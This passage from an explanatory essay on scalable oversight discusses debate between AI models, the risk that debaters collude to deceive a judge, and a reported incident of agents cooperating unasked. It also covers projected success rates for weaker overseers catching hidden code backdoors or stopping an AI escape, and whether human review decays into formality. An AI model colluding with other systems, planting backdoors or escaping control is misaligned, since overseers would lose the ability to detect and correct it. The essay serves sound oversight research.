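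In another comparison, the judge reads two arguments, one for each answer, with no exchange between them. Arnesen and colleagues, who trained models to debate, found this to be the strongest of the alternatives to debate. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come simply from reading both sides.

Debate also assumes that the two models really oppose each other. Advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and the July incident showed that agents can cooperate on a large scale without being asked.

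### Success rates at a fixed gap in capability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They then rated each model's skill in both roles on the Elo scale used in chess. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

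1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point gap there means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

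The researchers fitted lines showing how skill at each game rose with general ability, and used them to project how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger:

| Game | The overseer's job | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
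| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. In the other games, random play would almost never succeed.

These figures already allow for overseeing in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose the target is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in skill at the game, and that game skill rises point for point with general ability. Direct oversight succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, the gap in game skill at each step is 50 points, so each step succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, each step is easier and succeeds 55% of the time, but all three must succeed, which happens only 16% of the time.

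The trends across model capability are more encouraging than the success rates. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers improved more with general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved more, but only because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

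These projections are not forecasts for people overseeing today's models, because the overseers were all AI models of GPT-4o's generation and the researchers had instructed the opponents to misbehave. Many of the backdoors would also have been obvious to a person. The low rates are still a good reason to avoid large gaps, and an overseer of a new model should use the most capable assistant they have good reason to trust.

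### Growing assistance or nominal review

On one view, assistance will improve along with the models that people oversee. Better monitors will raise fewer false alarms, and the slopes for three of the four games suggest that overseers can gain at least as much from progress as the models they watch. People will read a smaller amount of more important material, as when someone checks a Lean statement instead of a thousand-page proof.

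Mitchell and colleagues argue that human review will become a formality. Agents produce more material than people can read, and they ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention, which is called approval fatigue. Reviewers also lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to step in when a system fails as the system does more by itself. Careless approvals may then become training data, which would teach later models that the approved work was good.

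Mitchell and colleagues present this as a position, supported partly by developers' accounts and research on older kinds of automation. They think better design can slow the decline, and recommend deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and helping reviewers keep up their skills. These remedies address fatigue and lost skill, but they wouldn't enable even an expert to read 100,000 runs.

Both views could be right, because a system of monitors can catch more failures every year while the people in it contribute less. An organisation can check whether this is happening by planting failures and comparing what the monitor catches alone with what the monitor and reviewers catch together. Reviewers can add to the monitor's catches only if they also read some runs it did not flag, though most of those runs will contain no failures.
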